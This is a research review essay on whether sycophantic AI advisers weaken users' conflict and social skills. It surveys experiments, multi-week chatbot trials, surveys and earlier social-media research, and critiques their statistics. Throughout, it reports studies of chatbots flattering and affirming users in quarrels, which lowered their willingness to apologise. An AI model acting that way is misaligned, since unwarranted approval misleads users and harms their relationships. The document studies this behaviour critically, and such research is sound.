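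People who chose the most agreeable AI were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that its advice was the most objective. Nearly half of participants preferred one of the less agreeable options.

In Cheng's Studies 2a and 3, people who received affirming AI responses also rated themselves about 13 per cent more likely to return to that AI with similar questions than people who received disapproving responses did. Returning to the affirming AI would expose them to more affirmation, but neither team checked whether anyone did.

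### The exchange in *Science*

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter about Cheng's paper written by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepted that affirming replies had reduced people's willingness to put things right but questioned the human benchmark in the audit. Meng argued that popular online comments and expert advice may not resemble what people hear in everyday life, and pointed out that humans are "also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

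The objection also applies to the experiments. An agreeable assistant may have deprived the man of criticism if his sister would have told him to apologise, but not if she would have told him that he had done nothing wrong. Cheng's disapproving AI resembles only the sister who would have told him to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human benchmark is perfect, because people use AI in several roles. They had compared AI with outsiders who had no stake in the dispute, since many users expect an AI to be neutral. The results were similar when they used paid online raters as the benchmark. They left open whether people closer to the user would agree with the AI more or less often.

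Meng also warned that making AI less sycophantic could make it seem less empathetic and less useful. Cheng replied by citing Study 2a, in which a warm tone did not account for the harm. That result suggests developers could keep the warmth while removing unwarranted approval. But this doesn't fully answer Meng's concern, because people can enjoy the approval itself, as Rathje's third experiment showed.

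### From a changed mind to a lost skill

Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the *Science* paper, told Stanford University that sycophancy was making users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". His experiments were narrower, measuring people's opinion of one quarrel and their willingness to make amends a few minutes after they read or heard an AI's view of it.

To get from a brief loss of willingness to a lasting loss of ability, one has to assume that the effect recurs and reduces practice. Take again the person who brings three quarrels a week to Claude, and has 39 sycophantic conversations a year out of 156. Suppose that each of those 39 lowered the chance of an apology by 25 percentage points, as in the letters, and that the person would otherwise apologise in 75 per cent of quarrels:

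apologies lost = 39 × 0.25 ≈ 10 a year

apologies otherwise made = 156 × 0.75 = 117 a year

This very heavy user would lose about a twelfth of the year's practice at apologising. If the skill faded at the average rate for trained skills, that would lower ability by less than 0.1 standard deviations. This probably overstates the loss, because the 25-point gap also includes any effect the disapproving AI had in encouraging apologies.

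The sum is based on every conversation being equally sycophantic, however long the person has used the assistant. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who studies the social effects of AI, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. She expects its effects to compound. They could also fade if people tire of flattery or learn to discount it.

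Cheng's team could not easily have tested either possibility on the same people, because at the end of Study 3 they told all participants whether their AI had been set to agree or disagree, and explained that its stance was not a real judgement of them. This was a sensible way to protect people's real relationships, but it would also have weakened any lasting effect.

The experiments also stopped before the other person could respond. The man may end the conversation convinced that he owes no apology, then hear from his friend the next morning that she has stopped inviting him to things. Her reaction might undo the assistant's influence, or he might tell the assistant about it and hear that she is being unfair.

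## Studies that followed chatbot users for weeks or a year

The man with the cancelled dinners will see his friend again, and what she tells him may undo what the assistant told him. The assistant could weaken his skills only if its influence lasted through such conversations week after week. Several research teams have followed chatbot users in their ordinary lives, for between five days and about a year. They mostly asked about loneliness, well-being and feelings towards the chatbot, so they learned more about how people felt about their relationships than about how well people handled them.

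### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the trial most relevant to this question. They recruited a group of US adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned 1,364 of them to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. People in the three AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks.

Participants chose their topics from a list of 16. The researchers filled the list with actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because agreement can do the most harm when the user is making a mistake. Some topics involved no one else, so the trial tested agreeable advice about personal life in general, not just about conflict.

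Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. The sycophantic group still slightly preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). The sycophantic group was also a little less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). Both averages are well above the midpoint of 4, so most of these people were fairly content with their social lives.

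The difference in time they spent with other people was close to zero (d = −0.03). If the four groups were about the same size, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.12, which is consistent with a small reduction in social time but not a large one.

This is evidence against the simplest form of displacement, at least over three weeks, but it doesn't rule out a change in what people talked about. The man could spend the same evening with his friend as before and never mention the dinners, because he had already talked them through with the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that if agreeable AI made conversations between people rarer or shallower, it might affect perspective-taking and other social skills. They didn't measure these skills or the depth of those conversations.

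The closest measure of tolerance for criticism was a questionnaire on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong. Users of the sycophantic and neutral chatbots scored almost the same (d = 0.01). Users of the sycophantic chatbot also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person (d = 0.06), although Rathje's team had found such an effect after a single conversation. Weak evidence suggested that they rated themselves more favourably against particular people in their lives (d = 0.11, p = 0.08). If that difference is real, it would matter in a quarrel, because someone who thinks he is more considerate than his friend may not take her complaint seriously.

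In earlier research, people who felt understood by a partner became more intellectually humble, perhaps because they had less need to defend themselves. The sycophantic AI made people feel more understood than the neutral one did but didn't make them more humble, so the result on humility is less reassuring than it looks.

### Acting on the advice

The sycophantic AI's advice was also more self-focused and less prosocial than the advice from the other two AIs, and the people who received it reported stronger intentions to act on it. People may not act on an intention they form at the end of a chat, especially if doing so means confronting someone.

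Other research suggests that people do often act on what an AI tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had people talk with an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships. Participants later reported following its advice, as Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Tailored to you*, but their well-being was no better. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. An agreeable adviser could still persuade someone in a quarrel, because it can usually find a respectable reason for what the user already wanted to do.

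Following an assistant's advice can reduce or increase a person's practice at handling conflict. The man would miss a chance to apologise if he took advice to let his friend cool off for a month, but he would get one if he took advice to ring her and ask how the third cancellation felt. Counting how many people followed the advice would not distinguish these two cases.

### Why satisfaction may have fallen

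Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people began to compare the AI with the people around them. Participants felt more understood by other people than by their AI, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

To see whether this narrower gap could explain the lower satisfaction, the researchers used a mediation analysis. They estimated how much the type of AI changed the gap, then how closely the gap was related to satisfaction among people who had the same type of AI, and multiplied the two. The result was 0.079 points, out of a total difference of 0.19:

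0.079 / 0.19 ≈ 0.4

On this account, the man's friend understands him as well as she ever did, but she seems slow compared with the assistant he now has, which understands him at once, even at midnight, without asking for anything.

The explanation is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of AI, which makes the first estimate trustworthy, but they didn't randomly assign the gap. Someone who had a bad two weeks with her husband would feel less understood by other people and less satisfied with her social life, whichever AI she was using, and people like her would strengthen the apparent link between the two.

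The measures also overlap, because the gap is partly a rating of how well other people understand the participant, which is close to a rating of how satisfying those relationships are. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested how understood people felt by the AI alone, which avoids this overlap, and found that it did not account for the fall in satisfaction.

In the same trial, feeling understood accounted for 59 per cent of the shift towards seeking advice from AI, finding the conversations helpful for 48 per cent, and good mood for 34 per cent. These mediation percentages add up to 141 per cent because the three factors overlap. People who felt understood also tended to find the AI helpful and to feel better afterwards, so the percentages can't be read as the shares of three separate causes.

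Even if the comparison with AI did make people less satisfied with their friends, they might not get less practice at handling conflict. Someone disappointed in his friends may avoid difficult conversations with them, but he may also start one to tell them what is wrong.

### What the comparison group leaves open

As in Cheng's experiments, the difference in satisfaction could have come from a change in either group. Possibly the neutral AI made people more satisfied with others, by helping them see another side of their problems, and the sycophantic one had no effect. Someone deciding whether to use an AI for personal advice needs to know which group changed, even though a developer choosing between the two designs doesn't.

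The group without AI was the obvious comparison, but its members completed surveys only at the start and end of the trial, while the AI groups rated their satisfaction and their preference for AI during it. Ibrahim and colleagues report both main effects relative to the neutral AI. Their comparisons with the challenging AI mostly concern the conversations themselves. People found the sycophantic AI more understanding and helpful than the challenging one, and came away feeling better and more certain of their views, though no more certain than people who had used the neutral AI. The three AIs did not differ in their effects on general emotional well-being.

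Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice were more affected, and found no such pattern. That makes it less likely that the effects are limited to a vulnerable few, though a trial needs many more people to detect a difference between subgroups than to detect an average effect.

It is also hard to say what would happen after three weeks. Participants had four conversations a week with the AI, slightly more than the heavy user imagined earlier, but they stopped after 12. The change in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and then persisted. It doesn't seem to have grown steadily, so it would be a mistake to estimate a year's effect by multiplying the three-week effect by the number of weeks in a year. But people did feel more understood by the sycophantic AI as the sessions went on, even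 though the researchers wiped its memory after each conversation. An assistant that remembered the friend's name and the earlier dinners might have had a stronger effect.

### Trials of warmer and more personal chatbots

Some researchers have varied other qualities that might draw people to an AI. In Kirk and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants talked to an AI in 20 daily sessions. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, at several strengths. They also varied whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the AI could draw on earlier chats.

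Akbulut and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour had some effects on how attached people became. Access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on people's social and emotional health, although it made them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. Neither feature is the same as agreeableness, since a chatbot can seek the user's company and still tell him that he owes someone an apology.

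Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a shorter trial that dealt more directly with conflict. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to an AI about relationships, including how to set boundaries and repair strained relationships. One version of the AI had no information about them, one had information from their earlier conversations, and one had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

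How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether the AI knew anything about them. Familiarity may therefore develop with any assistant people consult every day. The researchers also concluded that seeking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. But everyone in the trial used an AI, so a change over the five days could also have come from answering the same questions about relationships every evening.

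In a two-day pilot with 119 people before the main trial, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional. They rewrote its instructions to prevent this, so the main trial tested a calmer adviser than the one they started with.

### Trials that looked for effects on social life

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, looked directly at whether people socialised less. They followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. They assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

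None of these differences had a detectable effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. This second finding is much weaker than the first, because Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the version of the chatbot but let participants decide how long to use it. People who already had less contact with friends may have used the chatbot more because they had more free time.

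The first finding doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either, because every group used one. If all nine versions had reduced people's time with friends by the same amount, Fang and colleagues would have found no difference between the groups.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or, as a control group, playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 people who finished did their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week.

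The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured with a questionnaire on matters such as belonging and enjoyment of other people's company. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the other group on days 7 and 14, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. If Replika had been satisfying people's need for others, that wish should have weakened.

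With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval for any difference between them extends about 0.3 standard deviations either way. Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed an effect as small as the ones Ibrahim's team found in a sample several times larger. They also asked participants to rate their own social competence on the first and last days, but the hypotheses they registered beforehand did not include this outcome.

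The chatbot also did not prove hard to give up. De Freitas points out that in a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. However, most worries about dependence concern people who seek out a companion app, and these participants had used Replika because researchers paid them to.

In *Longitudinal study on social and emotional use of AI conversational agent*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) used a more natural comparison by telling a control group to use AI and the internet as usual. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) reported that people who used the assigned AI over several weeks became more attached to it but largely maintained their relationships with other people.

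People can become attached to a chatbot quickly, even one with little personality. In Hwang, Li and colleagues' *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 people who already used AI companions talked to a plain research chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. A trial of three or four weeks is therefore probably long enough for people to start treating an unfamiliar AI as a companion. That makes the small and null effects on social life somewhat more informative, although a few weeks is still a very short time in which to lose a skill.

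### A year of chatbot use

Surveys can follow people for much longer than trials can, but participants aren't randomly assigned to use a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over 12 months. People who used chatbots socially later reported more emotional isolation on a single question, but they did not report less connection on a broader measure.

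When a single question and a longer questionnaire disagree, the questionnaire usually deserves more weight, because answers to one question can shift with people's mood or how they read a word. But the two may have measured different things, since a person can have plenty of friends and still feel that none of them really knows her. Neither measure would show whether she could settle an argument with a friend.

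In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, mentors, romantic partners and other invented personas. About a year later, they surveyed 439 of these users again. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17, meaning that one standard deviation more use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time). People who spent less time with others had lower well-being (β about 0.14).

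Multiplying the two gives the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through time with other people:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would have had well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced in-person interaction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person interaction "mainly" explained the association between chatbot use and lower well-being, but their estimates don't support this. The link that remained after they accounted for time with other people was −0.06, about two and a half times as large as the part explained by in-person interaction. The remaining link was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't show it was zero.

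The order of events is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen since the first. A user might have withdrawn from her friends because of the chatbot, or she might have moved to a new city, lost touch with them, and then started using the chatbot more.

Heavier users and people with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return for follow-up. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't show what happened to the heavy users who dropped out, the group of most concern here.

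About a quarter of those who returned (108 people) had stopped using the chatbots, which tempers the worry about years of use. Among the 331 who continued, about 42 per cent described their chatbots as supportive companions, 40 per cent as tools, and only about 7 per cent as advisers for reflection and support. Character.AI users are therefore an imperfect stand-in for people who ask an assistant who was right in a quarrel. But these categories can blur over time. People who used the chatbots intensively at first were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, and to tell them more about themselves, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier habits.

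### Teenagers

These trials and surveys recruited adults, so their results are mainly relevant to whether people lose skills they already have. They provide little evidence about whether people fail to develop those skills in the first place. No known study has tracked how teenagers' conflict skills change as they use AI.

Many teenagers could take part in a study like this. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. Far fewer use AI for personal support, with Ibrahim and colleagues putting the figure at 12 per cent of US teenagers, compared with over 20 per cent of young adults. Companion use can be so much more common than personal support because many teenagers use companion apps for stories and games.

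Milton and colleagues cite a panel study by Huang and colleagues (2024) that followed adolescents to examine whether dependence on AI harmed their mental health. But a teenager's mental health doesn't show how well they handle conflict, since a teenager in good spirits may still not know how to apologise.

The adult results may not apply to teenagers. An adult who became slightly more inclined to ask an AI for advice would still have friends and relatives to turn to, and would know from long experience what they tend to say. A teenager may still be finding out which friends will tell her the truth, and the same small shift might lead her to ask none of them. It might also make no difference, because she sees her classmates every day and can't avoid quarrelling with them. Three weeks of data from adults can't show which would happen.

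### What users say about their own skills

Some people believe that relying on AI has already changed how they or their friends deal with others. Milton and colleagues collected written accounts from 290 US chatbot users aged 18 to 25, 74 of whom considered themselves dependent on AI. The researchers also asked participants about people they knew who were dependent on AI.

The descriptions of fading social ability came from these bystanders. One described someone who was "not able to communicate with someone without asking a chatbot what to speak". Another thought people's relationships suffered because they were "consulting people less". Users who considered themselves dependent tended to describe losing other abilities, such as programming and thinking a problem through.

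This difference could arise because social skills are hard to judge in oneself, so friends notice a decline first. Or the bystanders may have disliked their friends' use of AI and judged their social skills more harshly as a result. One complained about receiving messages that a chatbot had helped to write, which would irritate many people regardless of the sender's abilities. The bystanders also described how someone behaved when AI was available, and a person who always asks a chatbot what to say may still be able to manage without it.

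Validation seems to be part of the attraction. Milton and colleagues asked about 15 chatbot features that might affect how much people used them. Only one, the way the chatbot validated or supported users' thoughts and feelings, clearly separated the dependent users from the others. These users mostly used ordinary assistants to make life easier, and very few wanted a companion. The man with the cancelled dinners would probably describe himself the same way.

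PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes research on internet forum posts by chatbot users. Some of them said they were ignoring friends because they preferred the chatbot's easy attention to the unpredictability of other people. If their accounts are accurate, they are getting less practice dealing with friends who disagree with them.

Other users report benefits. One of Milton's participants said the chatbot's constructive feedback had made them more sociable and better at communicating. In Liu and Ishfaq's *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), one of 17 young adults described preparing for a difficult talk by telling an AI how the other person usually reacted. He asked what wording would not provoke them and, "if need be, how to disengage". This resembles the rehearsal that helped people in the training studies, but nobody checked how the talk went.

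Liu and Ishfaq asked participants to imagine how a responsible AI should behave. In the conflict scenario, the user turned to the chatbot "not to take your side" but for help calming down and deciding how to respond, so participants were designing an alternative to an agreeable adviser. The researchers still saw a risk that such help could discourage reciprocity, the exchange of support that keeps a friendship going. If a user never asks a friend for help, the friend may feel less free to ask in return.

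These accounts can support some conclusions, because people usually know whether they asked a chatbot or a sister about a quarrel, and whether they feel nervous about having the conversation without help. Lost confidence matters in its own right, because someone who thinks she can't apologise without a chatbot may not try. Researchers can also use written accounts to find things to measure that they might have missed, such as how a person's friends react to messages written with AI.

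The Lend an Ear trial showed that self-ratings are a poor measure of ability, because they didn't match performance. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, the more humanlike people considered Replika, the more they thought it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21. But how humanlike they considered it was not significantly related to their social health scores. Participants may have credited the chatbot with a benefit it hadn't produced, or the questionnaire may have been too broad to detect one.

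The accounts also cannot show how common any change is. Milton and colleagues told participants the study was about dependence and then asked for signs of it, so they were bound to collect more stories of decline than of unchanged social lives.

The table lists the longer studies by duration. None of them tested how well participants handled a conflict without AI.

| Study | Length | Compared with | Main outcomes | Conflict skill tested by performance |
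|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | An AI that knew nothing about the user | Closeness to AI, disclosure, advice-seeking | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 daily sessions | A relationship-avoiding AI | Attachment, appeal of the AI, social and emotional health | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Neutral AI, challenging AI or no AI | Preference for AI advice, social satisfaction, time with others | No; self-rated intellectual humility |
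| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | Loneliness, social health | No; self-rated social competence |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | No |
| Hwang and colleagues | 4 weeks | No comparison group | Perceptions of the chatbot | No |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months, four surveys | Adults who used chatbots less | Emotional isolation, social connection | No |
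| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months, two surveys | Users who used chatbots less | Well-being, time with others in person | No |

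## Earlier comparisons: social media and friends who always agree

The longest of the chatbot studies lasted about a year, but the worry is about what happens over many years. Social media raised a similar fear, that young people who talked through screens would become worse at dealing with others in person, and researchers have had about 20 years to study it. Psychologists have also studied friends who repeatedly discuss each other's problems. Those friends may be the closest human equivalent of an assistant that is always available to discuss the same quarrel.

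### Less practice or more

Steinsbekk, Bjørklund and colleagues (2024), in *The new social landscape*, set out two opposite predictions. The first is that time online replaces time with friends in person and gives people poorer practice, because they miss the facial expressions and tones of voice that show how others took a remark. The second is that online contact adds to contact in person. For example, a shy 14-year-old who messages six classmates in an evening may have had six conversations she would never have started at school.

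Both predictions could be right for different people or different ways of using the same app. The first is close to the worry about AI advisers, and the second resembles the argument that people can use AI to practice handling conflict.

### Five days without screens

One experiment seemed to support the first prediction. In *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills*, Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues (2014) tested 51 sixth-graders from a Californian school before and after five days at a nature camp that banned phones, televisions and computers. The comparison group was 54 pupils from the same school who spent the week in class and used their screens as usual. Outside school, both groups normally spent about four and a half hours a day texting, watching television and playing video games.

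In one test, pupils saw 48 photographs of faces for two seconds each and wrote down whether the person was happy, sad, angry or afraid. In the other, they watched filmed scenes with the words removed and described what each character felt.

| | Camp, before | Camp, after | School, before | School, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 48 faces | 14.0 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Score on filmed scenes | 26% | 31% | 28% | 28% |

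The campers improved more on both tests (d = 0.33 for faces and 0.66 for scenes). On the faces, though, most of their advantage came from a worse start. The campers made 4.6 fewer errors than before and the other pupils 2.4 fewer, but the campers had started with 1.8 more errors and finished only 0.4 of an error ahead. Uhls and colleagues gave the campers the first test as soon as they got off the school bus, when they may have been tired or excited. The result for the filmed scenes is more convincing, because the campers started two points behind and finished three points ahead.

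Camp changed more than the pupils' screen time, because they also lived together in cabins, hiked and built emergency shelters as a team. Uhls and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of being in a group, being outdoors and having no screens, though they think the extra face-to-face time mattered most.

Even if the researchers are right, the result is only mildly worrying. A skill that improves within five days had probably not eroded much, and the pupils may just have started paying more attention to faces. The researchers didn't test the pupils again after the pupils went home. Reading a face is also only the start of perspective-taking, since a pupil can see that a friend is angry without knowing why.

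Later research with similar tests found a less consistent pattern. *Is Technology Enhancing or Hindering Interpersonal Communication?* found that how people communicated through technology seemed to be related to their general ability to read nonverbal cues, but the link with reading facial expressions was only marginally significant. The researchers grouped all platforms together, and they suggest that someone who looks at pictures and videos of people all day might even get extra practice at reading faces.

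### Two generations of American children

The sociologist Douglas Downey was sure that screens had harmed children's social skills, but when his son asked how he knew, he found no solid evidence. In *Kids These Days*, Downey and Gibbs (2020) therefore compared the social skills of 19,150 US children who started kindergarten in 1998, six years before Facebook launched, with those of 13,400 who started in 2010.

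Teachers rated the children six times between kindergarten and the end of fifth grade. They judged interpersonal skills, such as keeping friends and getting along with people who are different, and self-control, such as managing one's temper. According to *Tech not hurting social skills of 'kids these days'* (2020), a news release from Ohio State University, the later group did as well as the earlier one or slightly better in virtually every comparison. Parents' ratings were similar.

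Within each group, children who spent a lot of time on screens developed much like those who spent little, but children who went on gaming and social networking sites many times a day had slightly lower social skills. Going online so often may have left them with less practice at those skills, or they may have done it because they already got on badly with their classmates.

Ratings like these could miss a general decline. Teachers judge how well a six-year-old shares partly by comparing the child with classmates, so if a whole generation became worse at sharing, teachers' idea of normal might slip too. The later group also finished fifth grade in about 2016, at around age 11, when many would not yet have had their own social media accounts. The study is therefore better evidence about tablets and television than about social media.

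Downey now sees the fear of screens as the latest in a series of moral panics, after those over the telephone, the car and the radio. That history is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing that AI advisers weaken people's skills. But it can't show that the worry is wrong, because an agreeable adviser, unlike a radio, gives a verdict on the user's own quarrel.

### Following the same teenagers

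Two Dutch studies that followed adolescents over time supported the second prediction. In *Practice makes perfect*, Koutamanis and colleagues (2013) surveyed 690 people aged 10 to 17 three times. Those who used instant messaging more became better at starting friendships offline. Part of the gain seemed to come from the variety of people they messaged.

Vossen and Valkenburg (2016), in *Do social media foster or curtail adolescents' empathy?*, surveyed 942 people aged 10 to 14 twice, a year apart. Heavier users of social media showed a greater increase in both understanding and sharing their peers' feelings. According to Pacific Standard's *Can Facebook Foster Adolescents’ Empathy?*, the adolescents rated their own empathy on a scale from "never" to "always", and the researchers said that others needed to repeat the study.

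Steinsbekk and colleagues followed young people the longest. They studied 812 children from a group born in Trondheim, Norway, in 2003 and 2004, with assessments every two years from age 10 to 18. Interviewers asked the children how often they liked, commented and posted on social media, and parents rated their children's cooperation, assertion, self-control and responsibility.

When young people used social media more than usual for them, their social skills two years later were neither better nor worse than expected. They also spent slightly more days with friends in person (an average β of 0.10). Online contact therefore doesn't seem to have replaced time together in person, and may have helped teenagers arrange to see each other.

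Steinsbekk and colleagues offer two reasons why they didn't find the improvement in empathy that others had reported. First, liking and posting are mostly addressed to a crowd, whereas earlier researchers had asked about chatting, in which two people have to answer each other. Second, the earlier studies partly compared different people. A sociable girl may send more messages than her classmates and also learn faster how to treat other people, without either causing the other. Comparing her with her own usual level removes such lasting differences.

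The parents' ratings are a weak point in their own null result. Parents may know whether their 16-year-old helps at home, but they rarely see her make up with a friend. The ratings also changed very little between visits. Scores at 16 and 18 correlated at 0.75, leaving fairly little change for social media or anything else to explain.

None of these studies tested how young people handled an actual quarrel. Research directly about conflict tends to find worse results. *Attachment, grandiose and vulnerable narcissism, interpersonal competence, and problematic social media use* reviews findings that adults with higher Facebook "addiction" scores report poorer conflict resolution, and that those with higher smartphone addiction scores are less able to manage conflict. These findings compare different people, so they don't show that heavy use causes the difficulty. People who dread arguments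 may turn to their phones to avoid them.

New data on social media mostly cover outcomes other than conflict skills. *Exploring the relationship between social media use and loneliness in adolescents* (Feng, Lien and colleagues, 2026) combined 59 studies with 81,344 participants, far more evidence than exists for any conflict skill.

### Anxious teenagers

An average near zero can hide the fact that some people gain and others lose. One might expect socially anxious teenagers to gain the most from social media. *Social media behaviors and symptoms of anxiety and depression* explains that they may find online conversation less distressing, practise there, and use what they learn offline. Psychologists now make much the same argument for letting anxious people rehearse with an AI.

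Steinsbekk and colleagues found the opposite in Norway. Among young people with more symptoms of social anxiety, an increase in social media use predicted a small decline in social skills between ages 12 and 14 (β = −0.12) and between 14 and 16 (β = −0.06). They speculate that these teenagers compared their own social lives with the idealised ones they saw on social media and withdrew further.

The finding is tentative. For social skills alone, the researchers ran eight tests of this kind, four on social anxiety and four on closeness to a best friend. If social media had no such effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

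1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34

They found three effects, more than chance would usually produce, but none would be statistically significant after correcting for the eight tests. In the third, increased use between ages 16 and 18 predicted declining skills among those with closer friendships, which the researchers call a "rather odd finding".

Vulnerability to social media may also change over time. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, sent 297 Dutch adolescents six short questionnaires a day for three weeks, then repeated this six months later. For each adolescent, they estimated how social media affected mood, self-esteem and closeness to friends. The estimates from the two periods were only weakly correlated (0.05 to 0.25). A teenager who felt worse after using social media in the first period was not much more likely than others to feel worse after using it in the second.

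Some of that instability is probably noise, because an estimate based on one person's answers over three weeks can't be very precise. The first COVID-19 lockdown also fell between the two periods, and it cut Dutch adolescents' face-to-face time from about eight hours per weekday to two. But if the effects really shift, researchers may not find a fixed group of people at risk from agreeable AI. The man who cancelled three dinners might dismiss an assistant's flattery for most of the year but believe it in the week after his friend stops inviting him.

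Researchers have also struggled to measure social media use. Steinsbekk and colleagues point out that people's reports of their use match their device records only moderately well. They tried to reduce this problem by interviewing participants instead of giving them a form, and their main results held when they used the screen time recorded by participants' phones at ages 16 and 18. Researchers who study AI advisers can do better by asking users for permission to read their conversations. They could then count the quarrels users discuss, as well as the minutes they spend, and see how often the assistant took the user's side.

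### The fall in empathy that reversed

Sara Konrath, Edward O'Brien and Courtney Hsing combined 72 studies in which nearly 14,000 US students in total filled in the same empathy questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Medical Xpress (2010) quoted Konrath as saying that students were "about 40 percent lower in empathy" than those of 20 or 30 years earlier, with the biggest drop after 2000.

The scores fell by much less than 40 per cent. According to Language Log's *Psycho kids today*, average empathic concern, or sympathy for people in trouble, fell from 4.06 to 3.64, about 10 per cent. Average perspective-taking fell from 3.66 to 3.36, about 8 per cent. Scores on the other two parts of the questionnaire, which cover identifying with fictional characters and becoming upset in emergencies, did not change significantly.

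The 40 per cent probably refers to percentile rank. Empathic concern fell by about 0.65 standard deviations and perspective-taking by 0.44. A student with an average score in 2009 would therefore have stood at about the 26th percentile in 1979 for empathic concern and the 33rd for perspective-taking. Those ranks are 48 and 34 per cent below the 50th percentile, an average of 41 per cent. The headline exaggerated the change in scores, but even the smaller fall, of 0.44 standard deviations, would be large if it were real.

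Students' empathy may not have declined. The studies mostly used whichever students were available to psychology researchers, and the mix of universities and courses could have changed over the 30 years. The students also rated their own empathy. Language Log notes that women score well above men on empathy questionnaires but not when researchers observe people's reactions without their knowledge, which suggests that the answers partly reflect how people want to be seen. Students in 2009 might have been just as good at seeing another person's side as earlier students, but less concerned with saying so.

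*Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018* (2024) extended the analysis by nine years, added two large national surveys, and found that the trend had turned, with both empathic concern and perspective-taking rising after 2009. *The Kids Are Alright* (Konrath, Davis and colleagues, 2022), an earlier summary of the work, places the turning point at around 2008, with empathy increasing after the Great Recession. A much smaller study, *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?* (Vitaglione and Van Allen, 2024), tested 178 people and found that the decline had continued on a cognitive measure of empathy but reversed on an emotional one.

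The measured decline in young people's empathy began in 1979, when hardly any student owned a computer and 25 years before Facebook launched. Empathy then recovered between 2009 and 2018, as smartphones and social media became part of daily life. This timing is weak evidence for blaming Facebook for the decline or crediting Instagram with the recovery. The recession is no better established as a cause, since many other things changed at about the same time.

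Suppose a survey in 2030 shows that students have become less willing to consider both sides of a disagreement. The survey alone wouldn't show that AI advisers caused the change, though people will again be tempted to blame the technology. Nor would a continued rise in empathy show that the advisers did no harm, because empathy might have risen faster without them.

### Friends who go over it again

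Social media is an imperfect comparison because people mostly use it for things other than getting advice. People who want someone to take their side in a quarrel have traditionally gone to friends, who often do so.

The psychologist Amanda Rose called one form of this "co-rumination". Two friends discuss a problem at length, return to it repeatedly, speculate about its causes and dwell on how bad it feels. The man might spend an hour with a colleague working out what his friend meant when she said she was tired of waiting, and then do it again the next day. Co-rumination differs from affirmation because the colleague needn't agree with everything he says, but if they keep returning to his hurt, they have little time to consider how his friend feels.

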